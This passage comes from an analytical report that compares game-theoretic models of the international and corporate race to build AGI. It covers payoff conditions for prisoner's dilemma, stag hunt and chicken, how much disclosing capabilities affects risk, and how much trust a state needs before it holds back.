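Racing is dominant only if c1, the cost of racing alone, and c2, the cost when both sides race, are both below g. Evidence that a lone racer is dangerous is evidence about c1, so it may persuade a government not to race if that government trusts its rival to hold back too. It should not change the decision of a government that is sure its rival is already racing, because that decision depends on c2.

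Chicken arises much more easily here than in the original model, where c would have to be negative, meaning that haste made AGI safer. The RAND appendix dismisses a negative c as implausible.

How c1 compares with c2 depends on where the danger comes from. In this table, q is the chance that one racer causes a disaster, and D is the harm the disaster does.

| Source of danger | c1 | c2 | Games as the danger grows |
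|---|---|---|---|
| Any racing brings all of it | c | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma, then stag hunt |
| Only the first AGI matters | (1 − x)c | xc | Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt, then harmony |
| Each racer is a separate hazard | qD | q(1 − q)D | Prisoner's dilemma, briefly stag hunt, then harmony |
| Racers endanger each other | small | large | Prisoner's dilemma, then chicken |

Under RAND's assumption, in the top row, if one country races but the cautious one finishes first, both oddly still incur c, even though the winning system was built with care. If they instead incur c only when a racer's system arrives first, then with x at 0.25 and g at 2, racing is dominant until c reaches about 2.7, and cooperation is dominant once c passes 8. Between those values, the game is a stag hunt.

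If each racer is a separate hazard, the game is a stag hunt only for a narrow range of D. With q at 10%, that range runs from 20 to about 22. Outside it, trust would hardly matter, because a country should race if D is smaller and hold back if D is larger, whatever its rival does. Anyone who calls the AI race a stag hunt is therefore assuming that a second racer adds little to the danger created by the first.

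The danger of war could belong in c1 or c2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that AI could reveal the positions of missiles and nuclear submarines, which would make a preventive strike more feasible. One racer is enough to create this danger, so it belongs mainly in c1. Rendall and colleagues describe dangers that grow when both sides race, which belong more in c2. Automated forces leave commanders less time to decide, and because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, each side may believe it would win a war.

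Danger may also build up gradually. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously adjust their speed of development while safety research advances at a constant rate. Once the more advanced firm's capability passes what research has made safe, both firms face the risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The further the leader is ahead of safety, the higher this risk can go. The alternative to racing is *pacing*, in which the firms advance no faster than safety does.

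Fudenberg and Koh summarise the risk of racing as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make a permanent race worth the same to the firms. Two cutoffs divide the possibilities. Suppose a firm's profits grow at rate 2 with its own capability and shrink at rate 1 with its rival's, and that safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1:

- Below 0.5, the firms cannot sustain permanent pacing from a level start, because either would do better by racing for ever, whatever the other did.
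- Between 0.5 and 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium but permanent racing is not, since a leader would gain by slowing for a while even against a rival that never slowed.

In this game, a leader can reduce the danger on its own because the risk depends on the most advanced system. In the RAND model, by contrast, a country can do nothing about c once its rival races. Faster safety research also helps, because pacing then sacrifices less growth. If safety advances at 90% of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

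Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. That is doubtful, because the worst that can happen to a firm in their model is that its profits stop, while a government may fear conquest or the deaths of its citizens.

### Which game is the AI race?

Abraham and colleagues describe two possible worlds, one with g above c and one with g below it. They do not say which is ours, though others have.

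A blog post, *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), argues that AGI is a "permanent Prisoner's Dilemma", whereas overfishing and climate change start as prisoner's dilemmas but become stag hunts as the damage mounts. Nobody gains from an emptied sea, the countries involved meet repeatedly, and everyone can see the harm. AGI has none of these features, according to the post. A lead in AI does not wear out with use, the race may have only one decisive round, and a rival cannot easily see a failing safety culture. The post ranks each player's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), which gives (R, T, P, S) = (3, 4, 2, 1). It also ranks the outcomes for humanity, which does best under mutual restraint, while each player does best by racing alone.

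The post then concedes that racing alone is worth 4 only if the racer keeps control of what it builds, and that haste makes this less likely. That is most of what its opponents need, because if losing control is likely enough, T falls below R and the game moves towards a stag hunt. In the notation used here, the dilemma lasts only while c1 stays below g. Because damage can be hidden, governments might underestimate c1 for a long time, but that is no reason to think c1 is small.

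In *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, Babic and Wong (2026) argue on economic grounds that countries are in a stag hunt. They define a race as a contest over something two parties cannot both enjoy, such as the cliff-top game of chicken in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*. AI models are different because one country's use of a model doesn't prevent another's. A company can shut users out, as OpenAI did with users in China, but anyone can run DeepSeek's openly licensed models. The "stag" is the gain from trade in AI and from avoiding mistakes such as an escalation that starts with an exaggerated threat.

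If the loser of a race can use the winner's technology, B is closer to A and g is smaller. This is a good reason to doubt that racing is dominant, but the game is a stag hunt only if c exceeds what remains of g. The argument is also stronger for commercial AI than for military power, because two countries can both use a translation model but can't each have a decisive military lead over the other. Babic and Wong were writing about a decision to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, and they don't estimate payoffs. A government could accept their case for trade and still think the race to superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma.

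The arguments of Katzke and Futerman and of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are based on danger, so they fit the RAND model more directly. They imply that c is large, which puts T below R. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in a footnote that human extinction might be far worse than a rival's dominance. If a second racer makes extinction noticeably more likely, c2 could also exceed g. A state should then hold back even if its rival races, and the game would be harmony instead of a stag hunt.

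To call the race a prisoner's dilemma, someone must believe that racing adds little enough risk of disaster to be worth the better chance of winning. Suppose that speed raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. If the loss from a disaster equals the loss from finishing second instead of first, racing is dominant as long as it adds less than 25 percentage points to the risk of disaster. If the loss from a disaster is ten times as large, the limit is 2.5 points.

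Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and none from a pause. With that much added risk, racing is dominant only if catastrophe is less than about 1.7 times as bad as the gap. They support the 15% figure with surveys, including one of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. But those researchers were judging advanced AI in general, while the inequality uses only the risk that racing adds, which could be much smaller.

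### Why perceptions decide

A government can act only on its own estimates of A, B, x and c. Suppose c is really 3 but both governments believe it is 1. Racing looks dominant, so both race and each gets 3, when mutual restraint would have given each 6. The opposite mistake can help. If c is really 1 and both believe it is 3, they may hold back and get 6 each, whereas two well-informed governments would race and get 5 each.

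If only one government changes its mind, the outcome may not change. Suppose Washington comes to believe that c is 3 while Beijing still believes it is 1. Beijing races, and if Washington knows what Beijing believes, it races too, since it prefers 3 to 1. This is why Abraham and colleagues stress *common knowledge* of the risks, meaning that each side recognises them, knows that the other does, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

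Beliefs about the size of the prize matter too. *Why AGI is not like climate change* notes that claims about AGI's rewards need not be true to drive a race, as long as decision-makers believe them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a state that starts racing may also convince its rival that AGI brings dominance. They are more confident that racing changes the perceived incentives than that it changes the real ones.

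Roussel and colleagues think that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite the more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks later that year. But the perceived prize may be rising too. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. More fear of AI makes racing less attractive only if c grows faster than g, and the number of signatures does not measure either one.

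### Unequal stakes, uncertain arrival and changing danger

The RAND model gives both countries the same payoffs. If they differ, each has its own g and c, and racing may be dominant for only one of them. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that the United States may be concentrating on building the most advanced models and China on putting models to wide use. Suppose, purely for illustration, that second place is worth 8 to China and 2 to the United States, with A at 10, x at 0.25 and c at 1 for both. American g is 2, so racing is dominant for the United States. Chinese g is 0.5, so China would prefer to match whatever the United States does. Expecting an American race, China races too and gets 8, when mutual restraint would have brought it 9. (Unequal chances of winning are a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

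In the model, one country is also certain to develop AGI. If AGI might never arrive but is equally likely at either pace, every payoff shrinks in the same proportion and the condition is still g > c. But racing may make AGI more likely to arrive. Take the stag hunt with c at 3, and suppose that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving if both countries hold back and an 80% chance if either races. If both countries get a payoff of zero when AGI never arrives, R falls to 3, T to 4, P to 2.4 and S to 0.8, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual restraint now makes AGI less likely, and in this example even the country that comes second benefits from AGI.

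Some costs of a race do not depend on anyone building AGI. A preventive war, for example, could begin before AGI exists. If countries bear c whether or not AGI arrives, a lower chance of arrival reduces the expected value of g but not c. With c at 1 and g at 2, racing stops being dominant once the chance of AGI falls below one half.

These numbers make a halt to development much harder to justify than a slower pace. In the RAND model, two cautious countries still get AGI, which is why R is 6. Under a moratorium they get none, and if that is worth 0 to each, R falls to 0. T is 8 − c, so racing remains tempting until c exceeds 8, rather than 2. If c is below 6, both countries would prefer a mutual race to a mutual halt. These results depend on the assumption that coming second is better than having no AGI. If defeat were as bad as victory is good, with A at 10 and B at −10, R would be 0 with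 or without AGI, and the threshold would be 5 in both cases. Even so, showing that a slower pace is in both countries' interest does not show that a moratorium is.

Finally, c may change with time. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the chance that an AGI is aligned depends on when its developer deploys it. The expected payoff from deploying first is the prize times that chance, minus the loss from a catastrophe times the chance of misalignment, minus the investment.

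If safety research improves the odds over time, c measures how much safer it would be to deploy later. Suppose that a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 and that g is 2. If a slower pace would at first raise the chance of alignment from 90% to 93%, c is 3 and the game is a stag hunt. If it would later raise that chance only from 98% to 99%, c is 1 and racing is dominant. Two countries might therefore keep an agreement through the most dangerous years and abandon it when the technology was nearly safe. If extra time would not improve the odds at all, c would be zero even if AGI had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe. A danger that large could justify not building AGI, but it would not justify building it more slowly.

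## Unequal capabilities and degrees of safety

In the RAND model, each country chooses one of two speeds, and both are equally likely to finish first if they choose the same one. In practice, a country can skip one safety test or nearly all of them, and one country is usually ahead. Other models include these differences, and in them a country's best choice depends on the size of its lead, what it knows about its rival, and how much luck affects who wins.

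### Safety as a sliding scale

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins, so racing in this model means lowering s. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

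A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The *enmity* e is 0 for a team that doesn't mind who wins and 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Katzke and Futerman assume that states rank subjection and extinction equally, which corresponds to an e of 1. If a disaster is ten times as great a loss as defeat, e is 0.1.

The range μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which will seldom change the winner if capabilities run up to 10, but nearly always will if they run only up to 0.1.

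Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the team gains εse/μ.
- Its AI is riskier in the cases where it would have won anyway. That costs it ε/n.

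In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, because otherwise the team would change its safety level. Setting se/μ equal to 1/n gives

s = μ/(en)

If μ is larger than en, every team chooses complete safety.

For two teams with enmity e = 1 and μ = 1.5, s is 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears. With five teams and e = 1, s falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar effect when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, because the firms put more of the pool into speed. A country whose own companies race each other may therefore take more risk than a two-player model suggests.

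### How knowledge raises the risk

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with two teams and e = 1, if each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, then in equilibrium it chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A team with a capability of 0.5 chooses 0.25. Even a team with the maximum capability of 1.5 chooses only 0.75, the level every team chose when none knew its own capability. The winner's average capability is 1, so its average safety is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

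Risk rises because a team is harmed by its own lower safety only if it wins. A team that knows it is weak seldom wins, so it has little to lose by cutting precautions. Stronger teams then have to cut theirs too, or a weaker but more reckless rival could overtake them.

If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it chose 0.4 instead, the second team could win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.1, and it would prefer that small chance of success to certain defeat. Two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1.5 are often close together, and the risk of disaster is about 52%.

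| What the two teams know (μ = 1.5) | Risk when e = 1 | Risk when e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 52% | 30% |

Ignorance is safest in both columns, but nobody can choose it as a policy. Armstrong and colleagues thought it described AI research in 2013, when organisations knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Two governments that can read each other's benchmark results know far more than that. Their realistic choice is between secrecy and openness about capabilities. In the table, openness is slightly less safe than secrecy at high enmity and slightly safer at low enmity.

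The difference grows when ability matters more. With e = 1 and μ = 3, the risk is about 15% under secrecy and 30% under openness. Under secrecy, a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak, which becomes rare as the range of capabilities widens, whereas under openness it is likely whenever the teams are close in capability.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change the earlier model's assumption that the higher score always wins. In their model, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−m × lead)), where the lead is the difference in scores and m is what they call the *decisiveness* of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when it is 6, and 88% when it is 20.

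Learning one's own capability still never makes the race safer than complete ignorance, but publishing both capabilities now can. In the main example, with capabilities up to 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, publishing is riskier than secrecy only when m is above about 6. Two states that discover they are nearly equal cut safety sharply if a small lead is decisive, but they gain little from doing so if luck plays a large part. Other states discover that they are far apart in capability, and they compete less.

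Emery-Xu and colleagues think decisiveness rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much difference extra effort would make. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the United States accurately forecast when it would have a weapon. If AI follows the same course, openness about capabilities would help early in the race and do harm near its end.

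Emery-Xu and colleagues' historical cases are less convincing than their model. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He offered no proof, but the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the buildup might not have happened if capabilities had been public. Yet the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, after it knew that it was ahead. The case is also about how many missiles each side built, which is a poor measure of how much safety either gave up.

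A developer may also reveal its capability by warning others of a danger. In *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, Ding (2026) models a laboratory that can publish proof that its system is hazardous. A competitor learns from the proof that hurrying is riskier than it thought, but also has reason to think that the laboratory has made progress. Suppose that the competitor gains 5 from hurrying if the laboratory is at an advanced stage and 1 if it isn't. Either way, it loses 2 by hurrying and another 1 because of the confirmed hazard. The competitor should then hurry if it thinks the laboratory is more than 50% likely to be at the advanced stage.

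A warning can make a competitor hurry, so a laboratory with a valuable lead has more reason to keep quiet. In Ding's model, if the laboratory's only gain from a warning is a lower risk of an accident, it will issue one only when the protection outweighs the danger from extra haste, so such warnings reduce the total risk. This result assumes that the competitor can still catch up. If it couldn't, the same news would discourage it. Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Public records don't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's schedule.

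Secrecy creates a further problem when rivals can respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh find that a safe pace is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models until deployment, because a firm that speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. *Racing to the Precipice* leaves out this effect because its teams choose only once.

### Laggards who gamble

When capabilities are public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a closer race is always more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a closer race can also be less dangerous. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time and decide in each period whether to deploy it. A state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker, better-understood version that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the highest level of knowledge,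 deployment is safe. Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e and a disaster is worth −1.

In a simplified example, a laggard is sure to lose if it waits. Deploying now gives it a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 70% chance of losing. Waiting is worth −e and deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.7e, so the laggard should deploy if e is above one third. If its technology is so poor that it has only a 2% chance of winning, with the same risk of disaster, it should deploy only if e is above about 0.83.

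A laggard that catches up can deploy an equally powerful version with less risk, because it now understands the technology better. So when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, the overall risk falls if it draws level. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, it waits, and the danger begins only if it catches up. (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests this kind of pressure on human players.)

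Stafford and colleagues warn against concluding that other countries should generally help China catch up or help the United States pull away. They suggest that it may be better to reduce enmity, which never raises the risk in their model. When there are several equilibria, they study only the safest, so real states could do worse than the model predicts.

Their model also gives a reason for caution about safety research. In one example, with an enmity of 0.3, a leader and a laggard both deploy their most powerful versions whenever the risk of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. If the risk is above about 20%, both can wait in equilibrium. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would make each attempt safer, but it would also lead to attempts that would not otherwise have happened, so the overall danger would rise. Large enough improvements would reduce it again.

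In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research favoured restraint because it let firms advance faster without any danger. Here, it only makes reckless deployment somewhat less likely to end badly, which can be enough to make such deployment tempting.

### Pausing or racing from unequal positions

Roussel and colleagues go back to two options but let one state start ahead. Each state either pauses, with a safety level of 1, or races, with a safety level of 0.85. If a racing state wins, there is therefore a 15% chance that it loses control of the superintelligence it has built. The model has four other inputs:

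- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe victory is worth 1, and losing to a rival whose system is safe is worth 1 − W.
- The catastrophe cost, C, is the harm from an uncontrolled system, which is worth −C to both states.
- The noise, σ, determines how reliably the state with the higher score wins.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)). A state that races alone adds 0.15 to its score and lowers its safety by 0.15. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same contest, with m equal to 1/σ.

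Take two equal states, with W = 1 and σ = 0.2. If both pause, each wins half the time and R is 0.5. A state that races alone wins 68% of the time. If C is 1, each of those victories is worth 0.85 − 0.15, or 0.7, on average, so T is about 0.475. The same method gives P and S:

| C | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.350 | 0.270 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.275 | 0.219 | Stag hunt |
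| 3 | 0.500 | 0.272 | −0.025 | 0.015 | Harmony |

When C is 1, catastrophe is as far below defeat as defeat is below victory.

The exact cut-offs come from setting the payoffs from pausing and racing equal. Let L be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C > (W/0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × L − 1

Roussel and colleagues call this the cooperation threshold. If the rival races, the state should still pause when

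C > (0.85W/0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × L − 1

which is the threshold for pausing unilaterally. For two equal states, L is one half. Racing is dominant below the cooperation threshold and pausing is dominant above the unilateral one. Between the two, the game is a stag hunt.

| W | σ | Racing is dominant below | Pausing is dominant above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | C ≈ 0.76 | C ≈ 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.1 | C ≈ 1.59 | C ≈ 8.86 |
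| 0.7 | 0.1 | C ≈ 0.81 | C ≈ 5.91 |

Less noise makes racing more attractive because speed then has more effect on who wins. At σ = 0.1, racing alone raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%, rather than to 68% as before. A state that pauses alone is also worse off, which is why the second cut-off rises so steeply. A smaller winner's advantage lowers both cut-offs because winning matters less.

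With unequal states, each has its own pair of thresholds. Roussel and colleagues sort the results into four "worlds":

- In *Safe Harmony*, both states pause.
- In *Preemption*, both race. The prisoner's dilemma is one case of this.
- In *Trust*, the game is a stag hunt.
- In *Subversion*, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion cannot occur between equally capable states. Suppose that the leader is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than the 0.15 that racing adds, with W = 1, σ = 0.2 and C = 1. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins 73% of the time. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, the leader wins 56% of the time. The leader still does better by pausing, which gives it 0.497, than by racing too, which gives it 0.471, because any victory it wins after pausing is safe. The laggard wins 27% of the time in a mutual pause and 44% of the time if it races against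 a paused leader. Even with the 15% risk, racing raises its payoff from 0.269 to 0.306.

For this head start, both states race when C is below about 0.70. Between 0.70 and 1.57, only the laggard races. Above 1.57, both pause. The game is not a stag hunt over any range of C. When σ is 0.2, a lead of about 0.12 is enough to eliminate the stag-hunt range. If the states know each other's payoffs, trust then makes no difference, because for almost any C at least one of them has a dominant strategy. Anyone debating whether Washington can trust Beijing is therefore assuming that the two are nearly level and that catastrophe would be bad enough.

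The case where the leader pauses may not last, though. Fudenberg and Koh model a leader that slows down while the follower catches up. In one example, the leader has a capability of 0.20, exactly the level that safety research has made safe, and the follower has 0.10. If the follower would keep racing after drawing level, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once, a small difference but enough to make it race. If the follower would also slow down after catching up, the leader would do better to wait. A one-shot model leaves out what happens after the follower catches up.

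### Testing the thresholds

The cut-offs depend heavily on how the model represents a pause. Roussel and colleagues describe it as a temporary halt, but their equations treat it as a slower and perfectly safe way to build superintelligence. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them develops superintelligence even if both pause, and in that case the winner's system is certain to be safe. A paused leader can also beat a racing laggard 56% of the time, which would be impossible if it had stopped working.

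A true halt gives different results. Suppose that a state that races alone is certain to win, and that a mutual halt is worth 0.5 to each, halfway between victory and defeat. With W = 1 and equal states, the payoffs become:

- R = 0.5
- T = 0.85 − 0.15C
- P = 0.425 − 0.15C
- S = −0.15C

P is now larger than S for every value of C, so a state should never halt alone. Racing is dominant until C reaches about 2.33, instead of 0.76, and the game is a stag hunt above that. A large enough danger no longer makes restraint dominant, because the rival will build the system anyway, with the same 15% risk, and the state that has halted can no longer build a safer one first.

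The description of σ raises a similar problem. Roussel and colleagues call it technological uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such doubt makes a pause more attractive. In the equations, a larger σ only brings the two states' chances of winning closer to 50%, and superintelligence still arrives with certainty. If superintelligence might prove impossible whatever the states did, the better choice would stay the same, as in the RAND model. Their result holds for luck in who wins, but it doesn't support the idea that scepticism about superintelligence would help a moratorium.

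They also conjecture, citing Armstrong and colleagues, that more uncertainty about which state is ahead would make a moratorium easier to sustain. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this depends on how decisive the race is. In their main example, openness about capabilities changed from safer to riskier at a decisiveness near 6. The σ values in the examples above, 0.2 and 0.1, correspond to a decisiveness of 5 and 10, which are on opposite sides of that point.

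The 15% risk is an input that the modellers chose, and they use it twice. It is both the danger of racing and the amount that racing adds to a state's score. A lower risk therefore also means a slower race, although nothing about the technology requires the two to move together. For equal states with W = 1 and σ = 0.2:

| Risk if a racer wins | Added to its score | Racing is dominant below | Pausing is dominant above |
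|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.15 | C ≈ 0.76 | C ≈ 2.16 |
| 5% | 0.05 | C ≈ 1.21 | C ≈ 1.70 |
| 5% | 0.15 | C ≈ 4.28 | C ≈ 9.61 |
| 30% | 0.30 | C ≈ 0.29 | C ≈ 3.06 |

Comparing the second and third rows shows that if racing carries a 5% risk but still adds 0.15 to a state's score, catastrophe must be several times worse before restraint makes sense. As in the RAND model, the result depends on how much speed a state gains for each point of risk, which surveys of researchers' fears don't measure.

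Roussel and colleagues' claim is modest enough that much of this doesn't undermine it. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven's *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, says the model shows only that a pause need not be against a state's interest. According to the essay, the model doesn't predict a moratorium, and its threshold may not have been crossed. The essay adds that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing does them more good than harm. That inference is weak, because heavy investment doesn't show which game the two states are playing.

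The restriction to two options matters most. In the stag hunt with C = 1, victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and catastrophe −1. Defeat is therefore half as great a loss as catastrophe, so e is 0.5 in Armstrong and colleagues' terms. Against a rival that pauses, a state gets 0.500 by pausing and 0.475 by cutting its safety to 0.85, so it pauses. But if it could cut its safety to 0.95, it would get 0.506, so it would accept this smaller cut even though it refuses the larger one.

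Its rival has the same reason to make a small cut, and then each has a reason to make another. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet. With these numbers, the cuts stop only when both states have cut safety to 0.80, which is more dangerous than the option labelled racing in the two-choice model. Complete safety is an equilibrium only if C is at least 1.5.

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when capabilities are public and safety can take any value, the game has exactly one equilibrium in which neither state randomises, so there is no second one that trust could help the states reach. The model is a stag hunt only when the states must choose between complete safety and one fixed lower level. As Roussel and colleagues argue, governments often face such coarse choices. A treaty can also create one by drawing a clear line, but it would have to catch small violations as well as large ones,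 because small violations become advantageous first.

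## How confident a state must be to hold back

In a stag hunt, a state should hold back if p, its confidence that the rival will also hold back, is high enough. The payoffs determine how high p must be.

### Deriving the threshold

A state that cooperates gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p. A state that races gets T with probability p and P with probability 1 − p. Cooperating is therefore better when

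pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

or, after rearrangement, when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S)

R − T is what a state loses by racing against a rival that would have held back, so it is the price of needless suspicion. P − S is what a state loses by holding back against a rival that races, the price of misplaced trust. In a stag hunt both are positive, and solving for p gives the *belief threshold*:

p* = (P − S) / [(R − T) + (P − S)]

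A state should cooperate when p is above p*. If misplaced trust and needless suspicion are equally harmful, p* is one half. If misplaced trust does three times as much harm, p* is three quarters.

Nothing else about the payoffs affects p*. Suppose a racing rival would bring the same disaster on a state whether that state raced or held back. The disaster lowers P and S by the same amount, so p* does not change, however much the government fears it.

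### When the formula misleads

The formula is safe to use only after checking the signs of the two differences. The table applies the formula to the five games from the start of the report.

| Game | R, T, P, S | R − T | P − S | Formula gives | Cooperating is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | when p is above 1/3 |
| Chicken | 3, 5, 0, 1 | −2 | −1 | 1/3 | when p is below 1/3 |
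| Prisoner's dilemma | 3, 5, 1, 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 | never |
| Deadlock | 1, 5, 3, 0 | −4 | 3 | −3 | never |
| Harmony | 5, 1, 0, 3 | 4 | −3 | −3 | always |

In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever a state believes its rival will do, so the −1 in the table does not mean that any level of confidence is enough to justify cooperating. Deadlock and harmony both give −3, even though racing is always better in deadlock and cooperating is always better in harmony, so a negative value alone does not show which choice is better.

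The formula gives a plausible probability in Chicken too, but there p* is a maximum level of trust; it is a minimum only in a stag hunt. Both differences are negative in Chicken, which reverses the inequality, so a state wants to hold back only if it puts the chance that its rival will hold back at one third or less.

### Thresholds in the RAND model

The thresholds in the rest of this section are calculated from the models' payoffs; the modellers do not give them. For the RAND payoffs, P − S is g and R − T is c − g. They add up to c, so

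p* = g/c

Racing brings a country the gain g whatever its rival does. It adds the shared cost c only if the rival holds back, because a racing rival would have created that cost anyway. If the country believes its rival will hold back with probability p, the expected added cost of racing is pc, and the country should hold back when pc is greater than g.

With g at 2 and c at 3, p* is two thirds. A country that is 60% confident gets 4.2 on average by racing and 4.0 by holding back. At 70%, it gets 4.4 by racing and 4.5 by holding back. If c rises to 8, p* falls to one quarter. If c is 1, the formula gives 2, which no probability can reach, so racing is dominant.

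Abraham and colleagues write that in all their games a country will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will. With c at 3, it will want to accelerate even if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is only slightly more than one third.

Countries with different payoffs also need different amounts of trust. Suppose that second place is worth 8 to China and 2 to the United States, as in the earlier example, but that c is 3 for both. Then g is 2 for the United States and 0.5 for China. To hold back, the United States must be 67% confident that China will too, while China need only be 17% confident that the United States will. If each thinks the other is equally likely to race or hold back, China holds back and the United States races.

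The threshold can also be put in terms of risk. In the earlier example where a disaster is ten times as great a loss as finishing second, racing is dominant until it adds 2.5 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Above that, p* is 2.5 divided by the number of points added:

| Risk that racing adds | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 3 points | 83% |
| 5 points | 50% |
| 10 points | 25% |

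A government that has only just accepted that racing is too dangerous needs to be almost certain that its rival will hold back. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* treats an agreement as feasible, in game-theoretic terms, as soon as the game becomes a stag hunt, but at that point a state needs to be completely certain that its rival will hold back (p* = 1).

In that post's model, victory is worth W, defeat −W and loss of control −D, and the winner loses control with probability d. The racing gain is (1 − d)W and the shared cost is dD, so p* is (1 − d)W/(dD). If D is nine times W, the game becomes a stag hunt when d reaches 10%, but a state would still have to be certain that its rival would hold back. It would need 63% confidence at a d of 15%, 44% at 20% and 26% at 30%. The post concedes that "the hard part is verification and assurance".

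The worse defeat would be, the more trust a state needs before it holds back, though the severity of defeat does not affect when this game becomes a stag hunt. With d at 20% and D still nine times W, p* is 29% if defeat is worth 0, 44% if it is worth −W and 62% if it is worth −3W. People who dread a Chinese victory can therefore accept that the game is a stag hunt and still have a reason to race.

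### The danger from a second racer

When a second racer adds danger of its own, racing costs a country c1 if the rival holds back and c2 if the rival races. The country should hold back when its expected cost is greater than its gain:

p × c1 + (1 − p) × c2 > g

This rule works in all four of the games that c1 and c2 can produce. In the stag hunt, where c1 is above g and c2 is below it, the threshold is

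p* = (g − c2)/(c1 − c2)

With g at 2 and c1 at 3, p* is two thirds if c2 is 0, one half if c2 is 1, and one third if c2 is 1.5. It reaches zero when c2 is 2, and if c2 is any higher, the country should hold back even if it is sure that its rival is racing. If c1 and c2 are equal, the country's trust in its rival, p, doesn't affect the decision.

Small changes in the account of where the danger comes from can therefore matter as much as its size. With g at 2 and x at 0.25, RAND's assumption and the alternative that c arises only if a racer's system arrives first give these thresholds:

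| c | Any racing brings all of c | Only the first AGI matters |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 33% | 17% |
| 8 | 25% | 0% |

Under the second assumption, racing alone is less dangerous, because a lone racer may lose to the cautious country and so do no harm. But joining a race also makes it more likely that a reckless system comes first. The first effect matters more when c is small and the second when c is large.

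### How much trust the "Trust" world needs

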